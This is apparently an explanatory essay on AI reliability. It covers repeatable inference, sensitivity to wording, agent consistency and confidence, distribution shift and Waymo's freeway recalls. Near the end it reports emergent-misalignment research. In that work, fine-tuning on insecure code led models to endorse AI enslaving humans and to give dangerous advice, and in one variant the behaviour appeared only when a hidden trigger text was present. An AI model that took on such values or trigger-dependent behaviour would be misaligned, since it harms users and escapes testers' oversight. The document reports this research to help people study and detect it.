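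Making answers repeatable for one user can slow down the server for others who don't need it. When Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together on SGLang, the server produced 931 tokens per second. When just one of the 11 required determinism, the whole batch had to use the slower calculations, and output fell to 415 tokens per second. Their alternative generates all text at full speed, then rechecks it in fixed-size blocks only for requests that require determinism. If a token fails the check, the system rewrites the text from that point. More than half of the requests needed no rewriting.

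Zhao and colleagues instead fill every batch to a fixed size with dummy entries. This produced 15 to 324 per cent more text per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but it wastes computation when few people are using the server. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes batch-invariant calculations for both training and use "with minimal performance overhead". DeepSeek wrote much of this software specially, so how much determinism slows a model seems to depend a lot on how much engineering the provider is willing to do.

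Deterministic modes don't always produce identical results. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, checked whether the raw token scores stayed exactly the same when they changed the batch, cut a prompt into chunks or reused stored calculations from earlier text. On one Llama model, vLLM's deterministic mode passed every test, and SGLang's passed with one of two settings. On a Gemma model, both modes failed some tests in every category. Most of these mismatches would never change a word of the output, but they show that a provider has to test its own combination of model and software.

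Qin and colleagues also built a system with a computer-checked proof of determinism, and it passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It runs on a single GPU, and the guarantee doesn't cover other hardware or number formats. That could be a problem if a tribunal hears an appeal after the provider has replaced its machines. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a way to get identical results on three generations of GPU, but only for one type of calculation within the model. A model update can also prevent an exact rerun, as the model developer Cohere warns customers who set a seed.

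### Does determinism hide what a model can do?

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that this effort has the wrong aim. They say a language model is a probability distribution over answers, and reducing it to one fixed answer hides both its abilities and its dangers. They would rather have stable probabilities and stable meanings than identical text. A safety tester who sees only the most likely answer could easily miss a rare harmful one. And if the fixed answer to some request is harmful, an attacker who finds that request can get the same answer every time.

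One experiment tested 17 models on standard language tasks and on reworded versions that should have had the same answers. It compared a single greedy answer with the majority vote of ten answers drawn at a temperature of 0.7. With greedy decoding, Claude was 79 to 82 per cent as accurate on the reworded versions as on the originals, and voting raised this to 85 to 91 per cent.

That is a reason not to judge a model by one greedy answer, but it is weak evidence about deterministic servers. The comparison changes both the temperature and the number of answers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of rounding. Joshi and colleagues define exact determinism as excluding random draws, but deterministic serving software allows them. SGLang's deterministic mode accepts a separate seed for each request, and the example in vLLM's documentation uses a temperature of 0.7. A tester can run the same prompt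 with hundreds of different seeds, get a wide range of answers and still repeat any of them.

If one of those answers is harmful, the developer can reproduce it exactly and examine it. Joshi and colleagues accept that deterministic modes are essential for debugging and regression testing (checking that an update hasn't broken something that used to work).

Rounding differences would be a poor way to survey a model's behaviour. In the Feynman experiment, the two continuations must have been nearly equal in probability for rounding to change which one the model produced, yet one appeared 992 times and the other 8 times. Random draws at a temperature of 1 would have split much more evenly between them. The lopsided count reflects how the server happened to group the requests more than the probabilities the model assigned to the continuations.

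### Audits, repairs and appeals

If the cleaner appeals, a good log may be enough to show the tribunal what the assistant told her. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that stores each of the model's replies and replays the stored copy instead of running the model again. But to find out what the assistant would have said if her savings had been lower, the tribunal has to change that figure and rerun the model. If reruns are deterministic, it can attribute any difference to the changed prompt rather than to a busier server. Deterministic reruns help engineers test a repair in the same way, and they can also help outsiders check a provider's computation.

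For an agent, the tribunal would need to compare the actions taken as well as the final decision. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, had Claude Sonnet 4 handle 50 invented data problems three times each, at the provider's default settings. The model reached the same decision all three times in 84 per cent of cases, but used the same tools in the same order in only 26 per cent. In one case, all three runs decided to quarantine a faulty trade record, but only one called the tool for alerting a human. A benefits office that recorded only the decisions would miss this difference.

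Making reruns exact doesn't make the answers more accurate. Qin and colleagues note that a system that always scored zero would still count as deterministic. A repeatable answer can also change when the task is reworded, as Claude's results with greedy decoding show.

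## Sensitivity to how a request is worded

Suppose the benefits office turns off the random draw and its supplier removes the rounding differences. The assistant now always gives the same answer to the same message. The cleaner writes "I look after my mother", and the assistant tells her that she qualifies. A neighbour in the same position writes "I am my mother's carer", and it tells him that he doesn't. Neither of them would discover the problem by sending the same message again.

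Prompt sensitivity can occur without any chance involved, because two wordings of the same request are different inputs to the function the model computes. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) analyses it with a Taylor expansion, a standard way to approximate how much a function's output changes when its input changes. In the simplest version, the change is roughly the distance between the two inputs multiplied by the steepness of the function. Training can make the function flatter between equivalent wordings, but the calculation doesn't guarantee that the two answers will match.

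### What counts as the same request

To measure prompt sensitivity, researchers must first decide which wordings are equivalent. If the benefit rules define a carer as someone who provides at least 35 hours of care a week, "I am my mother's carer" claims more than "I look after my mother", and the assistant might be right to answer differently. *JudgeSense* (2026), a test of language models that grade other models' answers, calls equivalence an assumption for this reason. Its developers checked that paired instructions asked for the same set of answers and that neither reversed the question. They accept that these checks can't establish whether "factually correct" and "accurate" ask for the same judgement. If the two terms ask for different judgements, the test has measured the effect of a change in meaning.

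Researchers differ on which changes count as rewording a request. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting, using a formal grammar they wrote to vary capital letters, spaces, separators and the numbering of options. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, had a language model reword whole questions, removed near-copies, and used two more automatic checks to confirm that the rest asked for the same information. Human readers agreed with the checks on 92 to 98 per cent of pairs, depending on the dataset.

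Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, accepted any rewording that would lead a reader who had never seen the original to the same answer. That let them recast maths problems for an artist or a detective, add irrelevant text and turn statements into questions. In one example, the third of four books in the original problem is 5 mm thinner than the second. In the part of the rewording that they print, this becomes a question about how much thinner it is. The model Phi-4 replied that it didn't have enough information, which is correct if the full rewording never gives the figure.

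### Formatting tests and rigid marking

In an early study, Sclar and colleagues tested open models such as Meta's Llama 2 on 53 tasks, using ten prompt formats for each. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points of accuracy, and the largest was 76 points. Neither larger models nor extra training to follow instructions eliminated the gaps. Formatting could also change which model scored higher. When one of two Llama 2 models beat the other by at least two points in one format, it lost by at least two points in another format about 14 per cent of the time.

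However, these tests marked the models' answers rigidly. The main method compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the permitted answers, and the alternative required the output to begin with the expected text. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from this kind of marking. A model may give the right answer in a form the marking program doesn't recognise, and a change of template can make this more common.

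They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each, and marked the answers both by rigid rules and by having another language model judge whether each written answer matched the correct one. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25 to 90 per cent under rigid marking, with a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. With the language model as judge, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable. The marking method made little difference on a maths benchmark whose marking program already recognised equivalent expressions, as one would expect if rigid marking was the problem.

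This is a strong objection to the largest numbers from 2023, but much of the evidence for sensitivity to wording still stands. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73 per cent of questions, the answer was right under every template or wrong under every template, which Hua and colleagues read as evidence that wording has little effect. But the other 27 per cent got a right answer under some templates and a wrong one under others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, that share was 48 per cent. Each template was apparently run only once, with greedy decoding, so numerical rounding may account for some of these changes.

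A model's average score can stay the same even when rewording the questions changes many of its answers. For example, a model might get 80 out of 100 questions right with one wording, then get ten of those wrong and ten others right with another. It scores 80 per cent both times, although 20 answers have changed. Someone choosing between two models may care only about the score, but someone asking a single question cares about the answer to that question.

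Language models that mark answers are also sensitive to wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares 50 sets of marking instructions by features such as length, sentence structure and choice of verb. Grouping the instructions by any of these features explained the agreement between different models' marks no better than grouping them at random. So a simple style rule, such as keeping the instructions short, is unlikely to solve the problem. But in the study by Hua and colleagues, the model's marks closely matched the human ones, so this sensitivity is not a reason to go back to rigid marking.

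### Steady averages, changing answers

More recent studies have marked answers less rigidly and compared results for individual questions. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on facts and maths with deterministic decoding, and accepted equivalent answers such as 0.25 and 1/4. Rewording usually changed average accuracy by less than five points. But for some combinations of model and benchmark, the mark for a question's original wording differed from its most common mark across all wordings in up to 23 per cent of cases. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that 15 to 30 per cent of questions received at least two different answers across rewordings.

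Thakur and colleagues report much wider ranges. On primary-school maths, Phi-4 got 93.4 per cent of the original problems right. It got every wording right for only 38.2 per cent of problems, and at least one wording right for 99.2 per cent. The worst-case figure depends heavily on how many rewordings the researchers try. Problems had about 20 on average across the study, and a model with an independent 95 per cent chance of success on each would get all 20 right only 36 per cent of the time. The worst case is therefore a poor measure of what a typical applicant will experience.

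They also conclude that strong models lose more accuracy from rewording than they gain, while the weakest often gain more than they lose. This is partly because a model that already gets 93 per cent of questions right can lose up to 93 percentage points but gain at most seven.

Some tests find that rewording has no measurable effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of whether models protect a living being or an object first, compares 262 scenarios with reworded versions that two other models had accepted as equivalent. Across the four models tested, rewording caused no statistically reliable shift in how often the models put the living being first. This is good evidence that the study's overall result doesn't depend on its exact wording, but responses to individual scenarios could still have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out.

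### Separating wording from chance

If the office sends the assistant ten wordings of the cleaner's message and gets seven "yes" answers and three "no" answers, it can't tell whether the wording or the random draw caused the disagreement. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, warn that studies with one answer per prompt often confuse the two. To separate them, the office has to send each wording several times. It can then count "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and split the variance:

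```
total variance = average variance within a wording
               + variance between the wordings' averages
```

If a wording gets "yes" with probability *p*, the variance within it is *p*(1 − *p*). That part comes from chance, including any rounding differences. The variance between the averages comes from the wording. Consider two versions of the assistant that both say "yes" 70 per cent of the time overall:

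| | Random draw on | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "yes" | 90% for half the wordings, 50% for the other half | 100% for seven wordings in ten, 0% for the other three |
| Variance from chance | 0.17 | 0 |
| Variance from wording | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Total variance | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The calculations are:

```
Random draw on
  chance:   (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 2             = 0.17
  wording:  ((0.9 − 0.7)² + (0.5 − 0.7)²) / 2       = 0.04

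Temperature zero (rounding controlled)
  chance:                                            0
  wording:  0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)²     = 0.21
```

The overall disagreement is the same, but the office would need different remedies. With the random draw on, a majority vote over several runs would almost always return "yes" for wordings with a 90 per cent chance of "yes". For wordings with a 50 per cent chance, the vote could still go either way, so the office should send close votes to a caseworker.

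Turning off the draw would remove the variance due to chance, but might turn some of it into variance between wordings. If half of the evenly balanced wordings settled on "yes" and half on "no", the total variance would be about 0.19, all of it from wording. The office's answers would be repeatable, but the cleaner and her neighbour could still get different answers if they worded their requests differently.

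At temperature zero, taking a majority vote over reruns can't help. The office could instead have software restate each message in all ten ways and take the majority answer, which would always be "yes". Or it could replace the free-text box with a form that asks how many hours of care the applicant provides. Either change would make the answers consistent, but a caseworker would still have to check whether "yes" is correct.

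In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested four models on questions from three benchmarks. Each model answered seven wordings of each question, five times per wording, at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. The exception was a model that got only about 1 per cent of its questions right, which left little room for disagreement.

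On questions about common misconceptions, results from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B disagreed in 6.6 per cent of pairs with the same wording and 17.2 per cent of pairs with different wordings. Two yes-or-no results disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is twice the variance, so the split above can be calculated from these figures. Wording accounts for (17.2 − 6.6) / 17.2, or about 62 per cent, of the variance. With greedy decoding, results disagreed in 0.2 to 4.9 per cent of same-wording pairs across the settings, presumably because of rounding, and in up to 16.4 per cent of pairs with different wordings.

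Even with repeated runs, the office has to correct for chance. Five runs give only a rough estimate of each wording's average, and the error makes the wordings look more different than they are. In the example with the random draw on, this would add 0.17 / 5, or 0.034, to the true wording variance of 0.04. Unless the office subtracted this, it would conclude that wording mattered almost twice as much as it does.

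Some researchers measure the two parts separately. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) runs one wording with ten random seeds, then runs 30 wordings at temperature zero. This takes fewer runs than repeating every wording, but it can't show whether answers are more random for some wordings than for others. In the benefits example, an office that repeated only a wording that gets the same answer 90 per cent of the time would miss the wordings whose answers are as random as a coin toss.

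The split also depends on the task and on which prompts researchers include. Haase and colleagues asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 answers to each. The prompt explained 36 per cent of the variance in originality but only 4 per cent of the variance in the number of ideas. Repeated runs explained 11 and 34 per cent, respectively. But several prompts gave different instructions, such as to adopt a creative persona, so the 36 per cent mostly measures how well people can steer a model rather than how sensitive it is to wording.

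### Why there is no single best wording

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) found that using the single best wording for everyone rarely works in every case. On average, 54 per cent of the variation in results for individual examples came from the particular combination of phrasing and example. A phrasing that helps with carers' claims might therefore hurt with claims from the self-employed.

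Sadrieh tried to reduce this sensitivity during training. When a model trains on several phrasings of the same instruction, each phrasing produces a small proposed change to every weight, and ordinary training averages these changes. For 57 per cent of the weights, at least two phrasings produced changes in opposite directions, which partly cancelled out. Sadrieh's methods find the majority direction for each weight and average only the changes that agree with it. When training adjusted all the weights, the methods nearly halved the variation for individual examples with little loss of accuracy. Training on more phrasings alone raised accuracy but didn't reliably reduce the variation.

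Whether sensitivity matters also depends on what happens after a wrong answer. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* compares two versions of Llama 3 that had almost the same average accuracy on general-knowledge questions. The older version was ten percentage points more likely to get a question right in all five wordings, while the newer one was about nine points more likely to get it right in at least one. A programmer who can test each answer and try again might prefer the newer version, but a benefits office that sends out the only answer it gets should prefer the older one.

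When Faghih and colleagues used five different wordings instead of repeating the same one five times, the chance of at least one success rose by 1 to 10 percentage points, while the chance of five successes fell by up to 11. Repeating one wording would therefore understate the first chance and overstate the second. Testing two wordings of half the questions takes no more runs than testing one wording of all of them, and on most of the benchmarks it gave about as precise an average.

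### Testing the reliability of agents

An agent that misreads a request may take the wrong action. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, measured this alongside other kinds of unreliability. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. One of their two benchmarks, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web searches, calculations and work with files. In the other, τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

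The agents attempted each task five times with the same instructions. GPT-4o then wrote five new versions of each instruction, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of a hurried user. In separate tests, the researchers made tools fail and changed the format of data, for example by renaming fields or rewriting dates. They also asked the agents how confident they were, and had GPT-4o look for broken rules in the records. From all this they calculated twelve measures:

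| Property | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on each run; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar use of time and money |
| Robustness | Accuracy when tools fail; accuracy when data formats change; accuracy when instructions change wording |
| Predictability | Match between confidence and success rate; higher confidence for successes than failures; a Brier score that reflects both |
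| Safety | Share of tasks without a broken rule; severity of the violations that occur |

The score for consistency of outcome on a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three out of five scores 0.04.

All the models had low or modest scores for consistency of outcome. Agents often failed at a task they had completed on another run. They tended to use the same kinds of actions from run to run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can find more ways to approach a task. It isn't clear how much of the inconsistency came from random draws. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models ran at their default settings.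 Web pages and the simulated customer's replies could also change between runs.

Rewording affected some models much more than others. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading does limited damage, whereas a web search can go in many directions, and an early misunderstanding can affect every later step.

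These scores probably understate the problem. They divide accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals and cap the result at 1, so gains on some tasks can hide losses on others. Some rewordings also changed the difficulty. For example, one task asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but a supposedly equivalent version mentions both France and Paris, which reveals the answers to two of the steps.

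Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that the agents coped better with technical failures than with new wordings. The design of the test may partly explain this. The test triggered a fault in 20 per cent of tool calls, but in their published code outline, the testing software itself retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and then 70 per cent chance of recovery. Only about a tenth of the faults, or 2 per cent of all calls, would then reach the agent. An hour-long outage of an office's benefits database would be a much harder test.

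Overall reliability improved slightly over the two years of model releases, mainly on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The overall score leaves out safety, where newer models did better and broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. τ-bench had only 26 tasks, so one task is worth almost four percentage points, and the researchers tried only one set of agent software on each benchmark. The broad pattern is more convincing than any small difference between two models.

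### When a system's confidence is useful

After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. An agent is well calibrated if its ratings match its success rate, so that it is right about 80 per cent of the time when it reports 80 per cent confidence. They sorted the answers into groups by confidence and calculated:

```
calibration error = sum over groups of
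    (share of answers in the group) × |success rate − average confidence|
```

Even when a system's confidence is well calibrated, it may not show which answers are wrong. Suppose two benefits assistants are each right in 70 per cent of cases. One reports 70 per cent confidence every time, so its calibration error is zero, but a caseworker can't tell which answers to check. The other reports 95 per cent for every right answer and 30 per cent for every wrong one. Its calibration error is higher, at 0.125, yet the caseworker could catch every mistake by checking the low-confidence answers. The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21 for the first assistant and about 0.03 for the second.

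The study reports that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. But on τ-bench, every model was severely overconfident, and only the newer Claude models had improved, and only modestly. Confidence ratings were more accurate on GAIA, where Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident. Errors in a benchmark can distort these figures, because an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Calibration improved when the researchers removed the faulty τ-bench tasks.

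Most models' confidence ratings were also poor at separating successes from failures on τ-bench. An airline that sent the cases with the lowest ratings to its staff would have done little better than picking cases at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most models' ratings were of some use, but newer models' ratings weren't noticeably better than older ones', and some were worse.

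Rabanser and colleagues call an agent predictable in this narrow sense. The agent makes the forecast about a task it has just finished, with the record of its work available. This could help an office decide which draft answers to check. But the cleaner can't use it to predict the assistant's answer before she asks, and it comes too late if the agent has already acted.

A model that is highly confident in an answer may still give a different one when the question is reworded. Thakur and colleagues found that rewording also changed answers in which models had been confident. The assistant could be equally confident in telling the cleaner that she qualifies and telling her neighbour that he doesn't.

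## Behaviour in conditions unlike training and testing

Every forecast so far has assumed that later requests would resemble the tested ones. The manager relied on this to estimate the assistant's error rate from a thousand cases, and Jones and colleagues relied on it to extrapolate from hundreds of requests to tens of thousands. When later requests differ from the tested ones, a model can give a wrong answer that nobody saw in testing. It may give that answer on every run and in every wording, in which case rerunning or rewording the request won't reveal the problem.

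### What a test score is evidence of

Suppose the office tests its assistant on past applications, 95 per cent from employees and 5 per cent from self-employed people. The assistant is right about 98 per cent of the employees and 70 per cent of the self-employed. Then an advertising campaign reaches many more self-employed people, who soon make up half of all applicants:

```
in the test:  0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 70% = 96.6%
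in use:       0.50 × 98% + 0.50 × 70% = 84%
```

The assistant is exactly as good with each group as before, but its error rate has more than quadrupled. Researchers call a difference between the conditions of training or testing and the conditions of use a distribution shift. It can take two forms, which correspond to the two factors in this formula:

```
P(input and right answer) = P(input) × P(right answer, given the input)
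```

The campaign changed the first factor, the mix of inputs. The second factor changes if the government lowers the savings limit from £16,000 to £10,000. Applicants write the same messages as before, but the right answer is now different for anyone with savings between the two limits. An assistant that learned the old limit will wrongly tell them that they qualify.

The office would have to look for these changes in different places. It can spot a new mix of applicants by reading their messages, and if it knows the new proportions, it can recalculate the expected accuracy as above. If the test included no applicants paid partly in goods, the office can't do that calculation for them, because it has no accuracy figure to start from. A new savings limit doesn't show up in the messages, so somebody has to compare the assistant's answers with the current rules.

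In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) argue that an AI system could reach level 7 on the US Defense Department's nine-level scale of technological maturity, meaning that a prototype works in its operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. For example, an image recogniser trained mostly on desert terrain might struggle in a jungle. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but a desert field trial contains no jungle cases, so its success wouldn't show how well the recogniser works there.

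Browne and Bailey also contrast AI with mechanical systems, which they say usually fail in predictable and repeatable ways. This overstates the difference a little, because AI failures can also be repeatable. An image recogniser may misread the same jungle scene every time, but its users don't know in advance which scenes it will misread.

### Many rules fit the same data

Training finds a rule that fits the data, but the data rarely single out one rule. Take three data points at which the output equals the input: 0 and 0, 1 and 1, 2 and 2. The obvious rule is *y* = *x*, but this formula fits equally well for any number *c*:

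```
y = x + c × x × (x − 1) × (x − 2)
```

The extra term is zero at all three points. At *x* = 3 it equals 6*c*, so the formula can produce any value there, depending on *c*. Collecting more points between 0 and 2 would exclude this formula, but a longer one could pass through the new points as well, a problem called underdetermination.

The benefits assistant could have the same problem. Suppose every carer in its training data had savings below the limit and qualified. The rules "carers qualify" and "carers with savings below the limit qualify" would both fit those cases perfectly, but they lead to different decisions for a carer with £40,000 in savings. If the office builds its test from the same files, the test won't include such a carer either, and both rules will score perfectly.

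If the assistant has learned the first rule, it will tell the carer with £40,000 that he qualifies. It can do so at any temperature, on any server and however he phrases the question. As with assistant B in the earlier table, a majority vote over many runs would produce the same wrong answer. Agreement between runs is therefore very weak evidence that an answer is right, although disagreement is still a useful sign of uncertainty.

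The office could train several models with different seeds and look for new cases on which they disagree. Disagreement would suggest that the training data didn't determine the answer. But the models might all have learned the same shortcut, in which case they would agree on the wrong answer. A more direct test is to give the model an invented case of a carer with £40,000 and check its answer, but someone has to think of that case in advance.

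### What past behaviour leaves open

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, analyses mathematically what someone who has only watched an agent can predict about its choices in a new environment.

The agent is idealised. It behaves as if it had a causal model of the world, or an account of what causes what, and it picks the option with the highest expected score according to that model. In the training environment, the model correctly predicts the effects of every option. Observers can see the circumstances, the agent's decisions and the resulting scores, but not the model. These assumptions mostly make the agent easier to predict, since a muddled agent would be harder to predict.

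One of their examples is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, which can be called A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, but the type is hidden. The AI is then used for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at a level that only two of the five types have naturally. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that match all the past data and lead to opposite choices:

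| | Success rate of A | Success rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| Past patients, according to both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, according to the first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, according to the second model | 80% | 40% |

The models have to agree that, of the two types who already had that blood pressure, A works for one and B works for both. But nobody has seen the other three types at that blood pressure, so the AI's model could contain any belief about them. In the first model, A works for none of the three and B works for two. In the second, A works for all three and B works for none.

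An observer can still work out the limits of the difference in success rates. In the worst case for B, it fails for all three unseen types while A works for all of them. B would then succeed for two types in five and A for four, so B would be 40 percentage points worse. In the best case for B, it succeeds for all five types and A for only one, so B would be 80 points better. The observer can rule out a choice only when the whole range lies on one side of zero. This range includes zero, so the AI might choose either treatment.

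The observer in that example knew what the second drug did. Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that learns that the causes of some variable have changed, while nobody specifies how. They prove that an observer can then never rule out any choice, however much past behaviour is on record. In the medical example, the unknown change might give every patient the blood pressure never before seen in patients of their type. Past observations would then be consistent with the AI having a model in which A now always works and B never does, or one in which the reverse is true.

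Extra knowledge narrows the range, though in this example never by enough to rule out a treatment:

| What the observer knows or assumes | How much better B could seem to the AI than A, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The causes of blood pressure have changed in some unknown way | −100 to +100 |
| The same, but 90% of the new patients have the level in question, up from 40% | −55 to +100 |
| The second drug fixes everyone at that level | −40 to +80 |
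| The second drug does so, but the AI's probabilities may be off by up to 10 points | −55 to +88 |
| The second drug does so, but the AI pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with at least 90% of the measured successes | −64 to +82 |

Prediction does become possible if the new conditions are common enough in the old data. Suppose that 90 patients in every 100 naturally had the second drug's blood pressure, and that B worked for 80 of them and A for 30. Even if A worked for all ten remaining patients and B for none, B would work for 80 patients in total and A for 40, so an agent that met the assumptions would not choose A. Observers can also narrow the range by learning how the agent's options work out in several environments, or by knowing part of the causal structure, such as which variables have no hidden common cause.

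The theorem about unknown changes rules out forecasts for unfamiliar conditions that rely on a good track record alone. It is easy to read more into the theorem than that. It covers every causal model compatible with past behaviour, however strange, without considering which of them training is likely to produce. It also excludes evidence from the system's inner workings. In addition, people who deploy an AI system usually know something about how the new setting differs.

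### Narrow training with broad effects

Several rules can fit the same training data, and the one a model learns can surprise even specialists. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 short programming exchanges. In each one, a user asked for help with code, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about politics, ethics or AI.

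The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what a bored person might try. In some answers it said that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave dangerous advice. Another language model classified about 20 per cent of its answers to eight selected questions as misaligned, meaning roughly that they expressed harmful aims or values. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the eight selected questions.

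The researchers trained other copies of the model to find out what caused the misaligned answers. A copy trained on secure code showed no such effect, so programming exercises alone weren't responsible. Another copy was trained on the same insecure code as the original model, but the user in each request gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a computer security class. This copy also gave almost no misaligned answers, so the difference apparently came from the implied intention behind the code.

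In another version, the training data contained insecure code only when the request included a particular piece of text. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when that text was present and hardly ever when it was absent. A tester who didn't know about the text would have found almost nothing wrong.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Some of their models gave misaligned answers about 40 per cent of the time. *Nature* published a version of the original study in 2026, with rates of up to 50 per cent.

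*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., OpenAI, 2025) provides some evidence about the mechanism. The researchers compared models' internal activity before and after the harmful training and found that a pattern associated with toxic characters in text became more active in the misaligned models. Artificially strengthening this pattern made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour.

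This fits the idea of underdetermination, because the 6,000 examples are compatible with both "write insecure code" and "behave harmfully in general". In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues trained a model to give bad advice only about medicine, but they had to penalise changes in its answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, training led to the general rule, which fitted the data with smaller changes to the weights. Training therefore favours some rules over others, and someone who knew which ones could make better forecasts than the theorem about unknown changes suggests. That knowledge was scarce in early 2025. Turner and colleagues mention a survey, taken before the original study appeared, in which experts found the result highly unexpected.

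Because sampling is random, the same question can get a normal answer on one run and an alarming one on the next. A tester who set the temperature to zero might therefore miss the alarming answers, but this setting would not undo the changes to the model's weights.

"Emergent" in this phrase means that the behaviour spread unexpectedly from a narrow task to unrelated ones, not that it appeared because the model was large. Turner and colleagues produced it in a model with only half a billion weights. A benefits office that trains its assistant further on a few thousand old decision letters runs this risk. If the office then tests only whether the assistant writes good letters, it won't know what else has changed.

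### Driverless cars and closed freeways

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, has one of the best-documented safety records of any AI system. Waymo reports on its safety data page that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. An independent study over roughly 50 million miles, described in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

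In the same year, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes closed for construction. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in July with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, lists 13 such entries. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs for closed ramps. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or may have wrongly given priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway.

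Waymo stopped or restricted freeway driving and updated the software. The new version was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June all 3,871 affected vehicles had the update.

Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting on 11 November. A spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the cars posed "an imminent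 hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where construction crews were working.

Waymo said that there were no injuries or collisions on Route 101 and that the episodes were largely isolated, but it paused freeway rides in every market. Rides on city streets continued. Later that month it issued two more recalls. Sinkewicz (2026) links them to closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. The recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, and the second concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

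Some people will read the crash figures as proof that the DMV overreacted, and others will read the closures as proof that the crash figures are worthless. Neither follows. An average over hundreds of millions of miles says very little about scenes that make up a tiny fraction of them. Suppose that one mile in 100,000 involved a construction closure, and that the risk of an injury crash there was 100 times Waymo's average:

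```
miles in closures:          271,300,000 / 100,000 = 2,713
injury crashes per mile:    100 × 0.67 / 1,000,000 = 0.000067
expected injury crashes:    2,713 × 0.000067 ≈ 0.18
```

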